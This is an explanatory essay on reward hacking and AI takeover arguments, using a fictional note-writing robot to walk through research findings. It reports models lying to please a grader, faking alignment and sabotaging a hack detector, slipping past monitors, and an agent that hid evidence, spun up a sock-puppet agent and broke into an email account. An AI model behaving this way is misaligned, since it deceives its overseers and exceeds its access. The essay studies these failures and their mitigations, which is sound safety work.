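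The same method worked for honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, although it couldn't finish its task without the tool. The documents taught one copy that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and taught the other copy the reverse:

| Stage of training | Broke its promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
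|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both columns, the late copies went against OpenAI's leadership, lying when it wanted honesty and mostly keeping their word when it wanted the task finished. In one run, which the researchers picked as a striking example, the model recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, then reasoned that the grader only runs tests, and broke its promise. A second experiment, in which the model was under pressure to falsify a report, gave similar results.

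The researchers' shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes an even simpler case. A user asked a late copy of the model for a random odd number, and stray text in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model answered 4, though it could hardly have misunderstood the request.

The documents didn't teach the late model to break promises, because it did so at about the same 87% rate before it had seen any. Its behaviour changed only when the documents stated that the grader rewards honesty. A grader that really did reward honesty might therefore produce honest conduct, but Højmark and colleagues worry that such conduct would last only as long as the model believed a grader was checking. Tests of a model's honesty would also be less informative, because a reward-seeking model would pass them.

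This evidence comes from a single training run, mostly on short tasks, with models that had no safety training and that OpenAI never released in that form. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish copies from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. Højmark and colleagues, who had to revise their own recipe many times before it worked, warn that a null result on a new model may only mean that the documents didn't influence the model as intended. But Turner's argument also gives reason to expect such differences, since some training runs may produce a model that pursues reward and others a model that has merely been shaped by it.

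### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

If reward-seeking depends on the training run, the variety of the training may be one feature that matters. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler toy model, in which enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at the start.

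Suppose a training run has 1,000 rounds, divided equally among several kinds of task. A habit that suits one kind of task grows 1% stronger each time that task comes up. Seeking the grader's approval starts out 10,000 times weaker than any of these habits, but it works on every task, so it grows 1% stronger in every round.

| Kinds of task | Growth of each habit | Growth of reward-seeking | Stronger at the end |
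|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,959 times | 20,959 times | habit, by 10,000 to 1 |
| 10 | 2.7 times | 20,959 times | habit, by 1.3 to 1 |
| 100 | 1.1 times | 20,959 times | reward-seeking, by 1.9 to 1 |

The total amount of training is the same in each row. Variety helps reward-seeking only because it leaves each narrow habit with less practice.

This seems to contradict the standard advice for goal misgeneralisation, which is to train on more varied cases so that pursuing the wrong goal no longer scores well. An agent that has only collected coins at the right-hand end of a level may learn to run to the right, and moving the coins around would correct that. But varying the tasks won't make reward-seeking fail in training, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader will reward always scores well.

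The calculation leaves out another strategy that works on nearly every task, which is doing what the user means. Variety should favour that strategy too, and a language model probably starts with a much stronger tendency to follow it than to think about graders. It earns a different reward from reward-seeking only where the grader and the user disagree. Each time a grader rewards something the user wouldn't want, reward-seeking becomes a little stronger relative to doing what the user means. On this reasoning, the danger comes from varied training combined with faulty graders, and judges like the ones Mahmoud and colleagues tested are faulty quite often.

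### Does cheating spread to other behaviour?

Unlike a system that steers a boat in circles around a lagoon for points, a language model that learns to cheat on a test knows what cheating is and what kind of character does it, so the lesson could carry over to other situations. In November 2025 MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents describing several ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making a program exit early with a signal that everything had passed. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training, which they chose because those tricks worked on them.

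The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked about its goals, in half of its responses it reasoned about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims. When they asked it to work on a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training afterwards made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved in tasks where it worked as an agent.

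The researchers prevented most of this by telling the model in its training prompt that reward hacking was acceptable. The model still cheated in nearly all its runs, but its misconduct elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. The reward and the tricks were the same, and only the meaning of the tricks had changed. The researchers' explanation is that human writing links cheating with other bad conduct, so a model trained to cheat against its instructions becomes more like a character that does both, whereas cheating with permission doesn't suggest such a character.

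So in this case the model's understanding of what its developers wanted made matters worse. A system that couldn't tell cheating from honest work would have had no reason to connect the trick with sabotage. The experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often, because the researchers taught the model the tricks and chose tasks that were vulnerable to them.

Højmark and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Dubiński, Betley and colleagues in which training with this kind of permission could still lead to unwanted behaviour in certain contexts. Good conduct can also spread. OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning on realistic situations that called for traits such as honesty improved results on dozens of tests, including some in fields the training hadn't covered.

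### Rules that a model knows and argues around

If a model's picture of its own character matters this much, developers might try to establish that character before the rewards do harm. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tried this with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. They wrote a constitution of five rules. Three told the model to avoid harm, be honest and never game an evaluation. The other two, preferences for certain cheeses and for America, made it easy to see whether the training had worked. They taught the model the rules with documents, example answers and reinforcement learning, and afterwards it nearly always chose the cheese that the constitution favoured.

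The model with the constitution also gamed the scoring less often than the original on a set of tasks that openly describe a flawed scoring method, such as marking a thank-you note by counting phrases like "grateful". It was no better than the original on programming tasks that could be passed only by cheating.

The researchers then trained both models on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. The original model's cheating rate on one set of impossible programming tasks rose from 3% to 38%. The models with a constitution also learned to cheat, even when the researchers kept rewarding them for following the constitution as well. They still cheated less than the original on tasks like the thank-you note. The rule against gaming evaluations therefore still had some effect, but it failed on the kind of task where the training rewarded breaking it.

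In a second experiment, the reward favoured answers to harmful requests that had been rewritten as mathematics problems. After 60 steps of training, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of these requests, while the models trained on a constitution did so for 60%. After 120 steps the rates were about the same. A model trained on a constitution without the rule against harm was slowed just as much, so that rule doesn't explain the delay. Including reasons for the rules also made little difference.

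The two kinds of model differed more in how they reasoned. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the models with a constitution argued that their rules didn't cover the request, for example because a home-made knife is only a small weapon. The original model argued this way before 34% of its harmful answers, and often treated the request simply as a problem to solve. Some difference was to be expected, since a model with more rules has more to explain away. But the models with a constitution had evidently not forgotten their rules, and reminding them of the constitution didn't bring their refusals back. The training also made some of their cheating harder to catch. On the impossible programming tasks, automatic monitors flagged a smaller share of their hacks than of the original model's.

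## Could a trivial goal really lead to catastrophe?

A model that argues its way around a rule may give a harmful answer, but that is a long way from a planet covered in cards. Urban's argument on Wait But Why covers the distance with five premises:

1. Turry's goal has no upper limit, so another note is always worth writing.
2. Staying switched on, gaining resources and keeping its goal unchanged all help Turry write more notes, so it pursues them.
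3. Turry values nothing else, including human life.
4. Turry becomes superintelligent too quickly for anyone to react.
5. Turry hides its plans until nobody can stop it.

If all five hold, killing everyone is a sensible plan for Turry, because people might switch it off or change its goal, and their atoms could be used to make solar panels. The argument hardly depends on the goal being to write notes. Urban also gives the example of a machine that has to write out as many digits of pi as possible and converts the Earth into storage for them.

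### Drives and paperclips

The second premise comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a system with a harmless goal can still do harm because it will have certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless designers explicitly counteract them. It will try to improve and protect itself, acquire resources and keep anyone from changing its goal. In *The superintelligent will* (2012), Bostrom developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because the same things are useful to all of them. His other thesis is that intelligence can serve almost any goal, which allows for a machine that cares only about notes. Urban also took the secret preparations and the sudden strike from Bostrom, who described them in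 his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

Omohundro also expected almost all such systems to protect the instruments that measure their success. By that reasoning, Turry would guard its camera against anyone trying to fool it. Real systems have often done the opposite, as when a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine removed the markers its detector relied on. This is probably because the detector measured what the researchers wanted, not anything the agent was trying to preserve. Reward tampering is therefore poor evidence for a drive to protect goals.

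Bostrom's best-known example is a machine that has to make as many paperclips as possible and turns the Earth, and then much of space, into paperclips. Turry has nearly the same goal, with cards instead of paperclips. But the owner of a paperclip factory does want paperclips, whereas Robotica never wanted cards for their own sake.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, has objected that people misread the paperclip example as a story about a badly worded order. He meant a machine whose makers had failed to give it the goal they chose. Its goal might be an arbitrary arrangement of matter, such as molecules that happen to be shaped like paperclips. On this reading, Robotica could write a flawless goal and still get a machine that pursued a different one.

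MIRI's current argument does not depend on a trivial goal. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) argues that superintelligent AI will very likely pursue goals, that these will very likely be the wrong ones, and that this would be lethal. Catalogues of badly chosen rewards do little to support this argument. Supporting it requires evidence about the goals that training actually instils, such as the case of the agent that followed the wrong expert around the coloured spheres.

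### Useful is not the same as pursued

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) distinguishes three claims in the usual argument. The first is that power would help agents with many different goals, and the second is that such agents will pursue power. The argument needs the third, stronger claim, that they will pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control of its future if they succeed. An agent may not go that far if it also values other things. Thorstad, for example, has many uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

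A small error in a machine's values isn't enough to cause a catastrophe either. Thorstad imagines a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea, which is misaligned but poses little threat. To cause a catastrophe, the machine must either care far too little about people losing control or have a goal that can grow large enough to outweigh that loss.

The second possibility shows why a missing upper limit matters. Suppose Robotica had told Turry to count human extinction as a loss of a billion billion (10¹⁸) notes. Mile-high stacks of postcards covering the Earth's surface would contain roughly 10²³ cards, so Turry would still score higher by killing everyone. Any fixed penalty fails once the machine can write enough notes to outweigh it. If the goal were capped at 100 notes, a penalty of 101 would be enough.

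### What the power-seeking theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) states part of the argument mathematically, using Markov decision processes. These are simplified worlds with a finite number of states, where each action leads to other states with fixed probabilities and each state carries a reward.

Suppose Turry comes to a fork. One path leads to being switched off for good. The other leads to a workshop, where Turry can settle permanently into printing, writing in cursive or standing idle. It cares only about its average reward over the long run, so it heads for whichever of the four end states pays most. The rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3 can go to the four states in

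4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways.

In 6 of these, being switched off earns the highest reward, and in the other 18, an end state in the workshop does. The best policy therefore avoids the off switch for three-quarters of the possible goals, although none of them includes survival. With N end states in the workshop, the share of goals for which being switched off is best is 1 ÷ (N + 1).

Turner and colleagues prove more generally that if the long-run outcomes on one path include a copy of those on another, then at least half the rearrangements of any reward function either favour the path with more outcomes or are indifferent. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli raise this fraction to at least three-quarters for a small example with four end states. They suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for the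 player in Pac-Man to die immediately.

In the theorems, power is the reward an optimal agent could expect from a given position, averaged over many possible goals. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a machine that has been switched off can expect 1/2, because it has only one possible future. A machine that can choose between two futures takes the better one, so its reward averages 2/3. With three futures, the average is 3/4. Power in this sense means having options, and gaining it need not harm anyone. Turner and colleagues note that optimal agents would tend not to break a vase straight away, since breaking it would leave them fewer options.

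Four assumptions separate this result from Urban's story:

- The agent acts optimally. Trained systems rarely do, although Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to carry over, and Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned behaviour.
- Every rearrangement of the rewards counts equally. Designers don't draw goals from a hat, and "write the notes, then switch yourself off" is one they could choose deliberately. Turner and colleagues concede this, but add that it may be hard to specify a reward without bad incentives.
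- The agent is far-sighted. If it cares only about its next reward, and the rewards are random, it is equally likely to take either path.
- The agent pursues the reward function. Turner later argued that a system trained with reward may not do so.

Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense, and they say they don't yet understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others.

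Other philosophers have reached similarly limited conclusions. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks what a rational agent would do if its desires were chosen at random, and finds a bias towards preserving those desires, as Bostrom predicted, and another towards leaving less to chance. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but doubts that it predicts much, because one often can't say which option gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. The idea predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

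### A hundred notes, then stop

Robotica could have told Turry to write 100 good notes and then stop. Suppose that each card has a 1% chance of a flaw that the camera can't detect. Turry can guard against flaws by writing extra cards:

| Cards written | Chance that at least 100 are good |
|---|---|
| 100 | 36.6% |
| 102 | 91.7% |
| 105 | 99.93% |
| 110 | all but about 1 in 60 million |

A person asked for 100 good notes would stop at about 105. A machine whose only goal is to maximize the probability of having 100 good notes would keep writing, because one more note always raises that probability slightly. Bostrom made this point in *Superintelligence* about a machine told to make a million paperclips. It can never be completely certain that it has succeeded, so it keeps making them. If the goal is exactly a million, it can keep recounting them instead.

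Robotica could instead accept any plan with at least a 99% chance of success. Writing 105 cards would qualify, but so might seizing a paper mill and writing a billion. Bostrom pointed out that a machine that accepts any good enough plan could still choose an extravagant one, because its goal doesn't rule it out.

A goal can also have a clear end point and still need enormous resources. Turner and colleagues cite the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's example of a machine that turns the planet into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. One proof would complete the task, but there is no way to know in advance how much computing the search will take. Writing 100 notes is much safer in this respect, because an arm and a box of cards are enough.

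These objections show that a limit doesn't guarantee safety, but it removes most of Turry's motive to take over the world. After 110 cards, Turry can improve its chance of success by at most 1 in 60 million. A takeover attempt would be worthwhile only if the chance of it backfiring, for instance by alerting engineers who then tear up the cards, were even smaller. Only a machine that was almost certain to win would try it, and Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence is most predictive for that kind of agent. A small penalty for effort would reduce the motive further. If each extra card counted against Turry as much as losing a tenth of a percentage point of its chance of success, it would stop at 105.

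Many requests to AI systems have an obvious end, such as an answer or a finished program. But businesses also set open-ended goals, as with the agent loop that had to keep increasing a website's sign-ups. The reward-hacking evidence partly supports the first premise, because it shows that people write objectives that omit limits they would have wanted.

### One goal or many?

Critics of the paperclip story often say that present AI systems don't maximise a single goal. Thorstad illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In it, a superintelligent machine has to cure cancer as quickly as possible, so it gives every living person tumours to speed up its trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine itself in that position, and it listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours, it replied that it wouldn't,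 because its purpose was to save lives and reduce suffering.

The answer shows that the model recognised a conflict that Russell's machine ignores. It is weak evidence of how a model would behave, because o3 recognised, when METR asked, that a plan it carried out was against the user's wishes. Thorstad's stronger point is that no known case of a system learning the wrong goal comes close to the total indifference the argument depends on.

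Some recent cases are still uncomfortable. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training of AI systems on human feedback, described one in Toronto in November 2026. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute had set a challenge for an agent based on Anthropic's Claude, and the agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the code's maintainer stood in its way, the agent hid evidence of its actions, created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the request, and broke into the maintainer's email.

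The agent acquired access and an ally because they helped with its task, much as instrumental convergence predicts. Whatever it had learned about honesty didn't stop it. But it acquired them for a single challenge, and nothing in Field's account suggests that it tried to survive or gain lasting power. Evidence of reward hacking shows that a model can pursue a score at the expense of its other values, which is a weaker claim than Urban's premise that the machine has no other values.

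### Could it happen quickly and in secret?

Urban cites a 2013 survey by Müller and Bostrom in which most AI experts doubted that superintelligence would quickly follow human-level AI. The median answer gave it a 10% chance of arriving within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. Bostrom himself thought a fast rise was the most likely outcome.

Expected timelines for advanced AI have since shortened, though experts still disagree. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave a more than 50% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. The researcher Ege Erdil put the chance at about 20%. They also disagreed about how much we can infer about later systems from the good behaviour of most current ones.

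Bensinger and colleagues support the idea of a rapid rise in AI ability with the example of the board game Go, in which AI went from never beating a professional to never losing to one within about a year. Go is a favourable case because a program can play millions of games against itself and learn the result of each one immediately. Turry would have to invent microscopic machines, and it couldn't check whether they work by applying a set of rules. Reward hacking is not evidence for or against a rapid rise, and experiments on self-improvement have so far shown modest gains.

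Secrecy matters because Robotica could otherwise have unplugged Turry. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that an over-literal machine would never be given important work, because organisations first require a system to prove reliable at less important work. A robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible would be sent back to the workshop the same day if it stole them. On this view, Turry would have failed long before anyone considered connecting it to the internet.

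The argument works well for crude literalism, but less well for gaming that looks like success. Developers have released models that cheat in more than half of Gray Swan's test runs, so failing a test doesn't always prevent a release. A system may also behave better when it expects a check. The digital organisms that played dead in their test environment did so without any plan, and o3's promises varied with what it believed about its grader.

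Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as a serious but manageable engineering problem, because developers can examine a system's internals and add other safeguards. They call the risk of a paperclip maximiser "speculative", meaning that nobody yet knows whether its assumptions hold for real systems. The evidence about concealment is also lopsided, because the record includes only deceptions that were discovered, such as the one in the GitHub case. Even so, Turry has to deceive everyone for a month while running thousands of schemes, and no experiment has shown anything comparable.

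### Catastrophe without a strike

The first half of Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* describes a different kind of disaster, one with no secret plan and no single powerful machine. Training works best on goals people can measure, so AI makes society much better at reaching those goals than the ones people really have. It becomes easier to persuade someone than to help them find out what is true, and easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime.

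Suppose every company buys a machine like Turry and rewards it for opened letters. The machines learn to make advertisements look like letters from a hospital. Regulators respond by penalising letters that draw complaints, and the machines learn to write to people who never complain, or to make complaining difficult. Each correction adds another measure, which works for a while. In Christiano's account, the systems eventually become so complicated, and so entangled with the economy, that people can no longer steer them, even though most measures look good.

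The evidence on reward hacking supports this story better than it supports Urban's. Imperfect measures are common, optimisation often exploits them, and the story doesn't require one machine with an unlimited goal, a rapid rise or successful concealment. But it works only if institutions keep failing to correct the damage, and experiments on models can't show whether they would. People have recovered from bad measures before, usually by noticing that something they cared about was getting worse.

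The second half of the essay describes a less gradual failure. Christiano feared that training could also produce systems that seek influence for its own sake and behave well as long as doing so helps them gain it. Many of these systems might fail together during a crisis such as a war, and people might be unable to regain control.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI's most important harms to build up gradually, but they worry about people and organisations using AI for their own ends. This could increase inequality, concentrate power and weaken the press and democracy. They consider these harms extremely serious but unlikely to threaten human existence.

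### The argument in November 2026

By November 2026 Christiano thought the danger was much closer. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano opened his Toronto lectures by warning of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen facing the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. He put the three-year risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

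Christiano bases his warning on training that rewards a high score instead of real help, and on systems that are learning to game the grading. A system that pursued its score would have a somewhat different motive from Turry's, because many scores, like the GOOD rating, have a maximum. Like the machine with 100 notes to write, it would gain little by producing more, but it might still seek control over whoever could lower its score. By the same reasoning, it would be dangerous mainly once it was very likely to succeed in taking control.

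This is why Christiano's timescale depends heavily on capability. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down, and a takeover risk over that year closer to 10% than to 1%. At full speed, he thought the risk would be significantly above 10%. If a takeover requires superintelligence, these figures imply a chance of more than 0.10 ÷ 0.33, or about 30%, that superintelligence arriving within the year would lead to one. In the passages quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), his main short-term worry is that AI is doing more and more of the work of developing AI, which could rapidly increase the amount and quality of that work.

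These are one expert's estimates, not measurements. The studies of models that seek their grader's approval support his starting point, but they don't show how often such a system would try to take control or whether it would succeed. Christiano also expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help only for the next few generations of models, so falling rates of cheating would not reassure him much.

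Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take the possibility of AI automating AI research seriously. But in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in the same week as the lectures, they argue that the pace of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but safety trials still take years. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that a program can check and on open-ended tasks. When they had leading agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

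If that gap persists, the rapid rise in Urban's and Christiano's accounts becomes less likely, because much of AI research is open-ended. But the gap could close, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test as models improve. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, disputes the broader view, arguing against the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly.

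The obstacles that Kapoor and colleagues describe also wouldn't all slow a hostile machine equally. Regulation delays a company that needs permission to sell a drug, but a machine may act without permission, as the agent that broke into the maintainer's email did. Physical obstacles are harder to avoid. Even if Turry ignored every law, it would still have to build its microscopic machines, find out why the early ones failed and try again, all without anyone noticing.

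## What helps when the goal cannot be written down exactly?

Robotica would not have to rely on such obstacles if it gave Turry a better goal before switching it on. The engineers could add the missing limit, rule out some obvious harms and then replace the rating.

### Three better versions of Turry's goal

The easiest change is a quota, under which Turry writes the notes that clients have ordered and then stops. With a fixed total, Turry loses most of its reason to acquire more than a box of cards. But the quota doesn't change how the notes are rated, so Turry can still fill an order for 5,000 cards by tracing one sample 5,000 times. The quota also limits the total only while orders are limited. If Robotica later puts a sales agent in charge of orders and rewards it for bringing in as many as possible, the total becomes open-ended again.

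Side constraints prevent some of the harm. Turry could be required to write only the ordered notes, use only paper that Robotica has bought, and injure nobody. Amodei and colleagues' doubt about such lists applies here, since this one omits electricity, noise and the client's reputation. Each constraint also needs its own measure. If Turry checks the injury rule by counting accident reports, it can satisfy the rule by preventing people from filing them. Read strictly, the injury rule would stop all work, because the van that takes the cards to the post office might hit someone. The engineers therefore have to decide how much risk to accept.

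Neither change makes the goal depend on the reader. Robotica can do that by replacing the rating with a count of replies. The machine's goal is then to write the ordered notes, within the constraints, so that as many recipients as possible reply. The charming, blotchy card that the camera would have rated BAD now does well. But people can reply without feeling any goodwill, and a card that reads "Please call us about your account" would probably get more replies than a friendly one.

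Replies are also slow and expensive to collect. Suppose 5% of people answer a card in one style and 6% answer a card in another. Robotica would have to post about 8,000 cards in each style to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. The camera, by contrast, rates a card in seconds. The company will probably keep a quick proxy for daily practice, and will then need ways to stop Turry from exploiting it.

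### Better judges and harder tests for rubrics

Developers can start by choosing a better judge. In the medical experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, a stronger judge cut the share of false progress from 39–65% to 15–21%. A strong judge need not be the largest model. On ordinary medical answers, GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the panel on 90.4% of criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B, which is about six times larger, agreed on 92.1%. Qwen3-30B-A3B agreed on only 61.9%, mostly because it gave credit too easily.

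A panel of judges should help if their mistakes differ. Suppose each of three judges overrates one draft in a hundred, for unrelated reasons, and Robotica counts only the lowest of the three marks. A trick note must then fool all three judges, and only one draft in a million would. Among 100 drafts, the chance that a trick note wins falls from 63.4% to 0.01%. If the judges share a weakness, the panel gives no protection against notes that exploit it.

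The measured benefits are smaller. Mahmoud and colleagues used their panel only to check results, not for training. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) tried an ensemble, a group of reward models that score together, in a small language-model test. The ensemble improved the true reward only slightly over the starting model.

Even a perfect judge can't make up for a bad rubric, and language models now write many of the rubrics. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests such rubrics on 169 questions that nobody can honestly answer from the evidence supplied. Each question has a certificate listing the claims that the evidence allows and forbids. A model writes a rubric for the question without seeing the certificate. An attacker, Claude Opus 5, then writes an answer meant to score as highly as possible. The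 attack succeeds if that answer violates the certificate but scores at least as well as an honest one.

One question required a single figure for the probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, but the evidence contained no such figure. A Claude Sonnet model wrote a rubric that gave full marks on one criterion for answering "0.0%", on the grounds that no trials existed. The attacker gave that answer and scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

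Across 150 of the questions, attacks succeeded against 8% to 26% of the rubrics, depending on which of eleven models wrote them. On 45 especially hard questions, the range was 36% to 98%. When three of the models wrote rubrics again with an added instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence, attacks still succeeded on 22% to 49% of the hard questions. No attack succeeded against rubrics that followed the certificates, but the final check used the same certificates. The result therefore shows only that a rubric can be safe once somebody has done the hard part of working out exactly what a good answer may claim.

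The attacks' success rate also depends on which model checks the answers. With the same 45 rubrics and the same attacks, it was 33% with Claude Opus 5, 67% with a Gemini model and 76% with a GPT-5.6 model. Luck matters too. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each hard question, and on 27 of the 45 questions, some failed and others held. A developer therefore has to test each rubric, even if the model that wrote it has a good record.

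*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses such attacks to repair rubrics. One model writes a bad answer that gets full marks, and a separate judge confirms that the fault is serious. Another model then revises the rubric until the bad answer loses marks, and the cycle repeats for up to seven rounds. In one example, a rubric checked only that an answer named Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also placed Paris in Asia got full marks. The repaired rubric includes the missing check.

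The researchers measured the improvement on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. The repaired rubrics favoured the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model had simply written, 74.0% for the best rival method and 50% for guessing. The bad answers themselves seem to matter, since the figure was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible faults without writing an answer that had them.

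The repaired rubrics also worked better in training, coming first in 13 of 15 comparisons across three small models. But another language model, GPT-4.1, graded those results, and Yang and colleagues didn't measure reward hacking directly. They also acknowledge that if the judge that confirms faults makes a mistake, the mistake can end up in the rubric.

### Adding up the marks differently

The way a rubric combines its criteria can cause trouble even when each criterion is sensible. Under the rubric for customer notes, inventing a delivery date earned 0.9 and leaving it out earned 0.8. Suppose Robotica groups the 2 points for a date with the 1 point for stating nothing false, and gives all 3 only if both criteria hold. Leaving the date out now earns

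(4 + 3 + 0) ÷ 10 = 0.7

and making one up also earns 0.7. Inventing a date no longer pays, though the writer still has no reason to prefer honesty.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests this idea on medical questions. Its "protocol-level" rubrics sort the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation. A group counts only if everything in it holds, and each group has a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its credit. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with different ways of combining the marks. They then measured coverage, which resembles the training score, and appropriateness, which rests on criteria that doctors wrote and that training never used:

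| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Ordinary sum of marks | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Ordinary sum, with shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Protocol-level rubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| One mark for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Protocol-level rubrics recovered about two-fifths of the lost appropriateness without losing coverage. Asking the judge for one mark after it had read the whole list did the same with far less work. Both methods still left appropriateness well below where it started. Protocol-level rubrics still add the groups' scores together, so a model can gain by writing more, and the answers ran to about 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training.

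The model with the highest appropriateness score in the study, 66.3, was trained without any reward, by imitating good example answers. This training also lowered its score on a medical exam from 65.2 to 59.5 and on a hard science test from 41.1 to 36.0.

The results for writing differed from those for medicine. Training with an ordinary sum of marks raised the model's score on WritingBench from 49.2 to 64.6, and two language models judging without a rubric chose the trained model's writing in nearly every pair. The paper leaves open why the results differed. They are evidence against expecting prose to suffer more than medical advice, but Heilig's nonsense experiments are a reason to doubt language models' judgments of writing.

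### Optimising less

Robotica did best when it chose from ten drafts instead of a thousand. The equivalent in training is a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

objective = reward − β × distance from the starting model

A larger β keeps the model closer to the starting model, but it also limits what the model can learn. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a penalty restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop nearly all learning. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add that such penalties work when the starting model is already good. A penalty that kept Turry close to its first clumsy letters would stop it from cheating, but also from improving.

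Liu and colleagues assume that developers know roughly how well the proxy correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, such as the starting model. Many different rewards fit that correlation. Their method repeatedly finds the one under which the current policy would do worst, then trains the policy to do better under that reward.

The note scorer makes a small example. Suppose Robotica knows how common each kind of note is, the average and spread of the notes' true values, and the scorer's correlation of about 0.70 with those values. With only three kinds of note, exactly two sets of values fit:

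| | Plain note | Good note | Trick note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer's mark | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| One set of true values that fits | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| The other set that fits | 5.1 | 6.5 | 17.4 |

Posting only trick notes would bring in either 17.4 or nothing. Posting only good notes guarantees 6.5. The best guarantee, about 7.4, comes from posting 92% good notes and 8% trick notes. Since trick notes are worthless, Robotica would get about 7.4 per note, more than the 6.91 it got from choosing among ten drafts. But it would still post some trick notes, to hedge against the odd possibility that they are worth 17.4. If Robotica could add that no note is worth more than 10, only the real values would fit, and it would post only good notes.

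One version of Liu and colleagues' method narrows the possibilities in a similar way, by considering only rewards built from features the developers have named. In five test settings, including traffic control and blood glucose control, their method had better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty. The version with named features lost some of its advantage when the true reward depended on features the developers had left out.

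The method needs a value for the correlation, and nobody has a principled way to choose one. The researchers tried several for each task and chose values from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. The method also assumes the worst about anything the reference policy never does, which rules out good new behavior along with bad.

### Knowing when to stop

A developer can also let training run freely and stop it before the damage outweighs the benefit. A held-out measure can show when to stop, unlike the training score, which usually keeps rising. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the score on the doctors' criteria fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps of ordinary training. AIDE²'s hidden grading served a similar purpose.

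A held-out measure stays independent only if developers use it sparingly. If Robotica trained 100 versions of Turry and sold the one whose cards drew the most replies, it would be running best-of-n on replies, and it might well select a version that wrote alarming messages about people's accounts.

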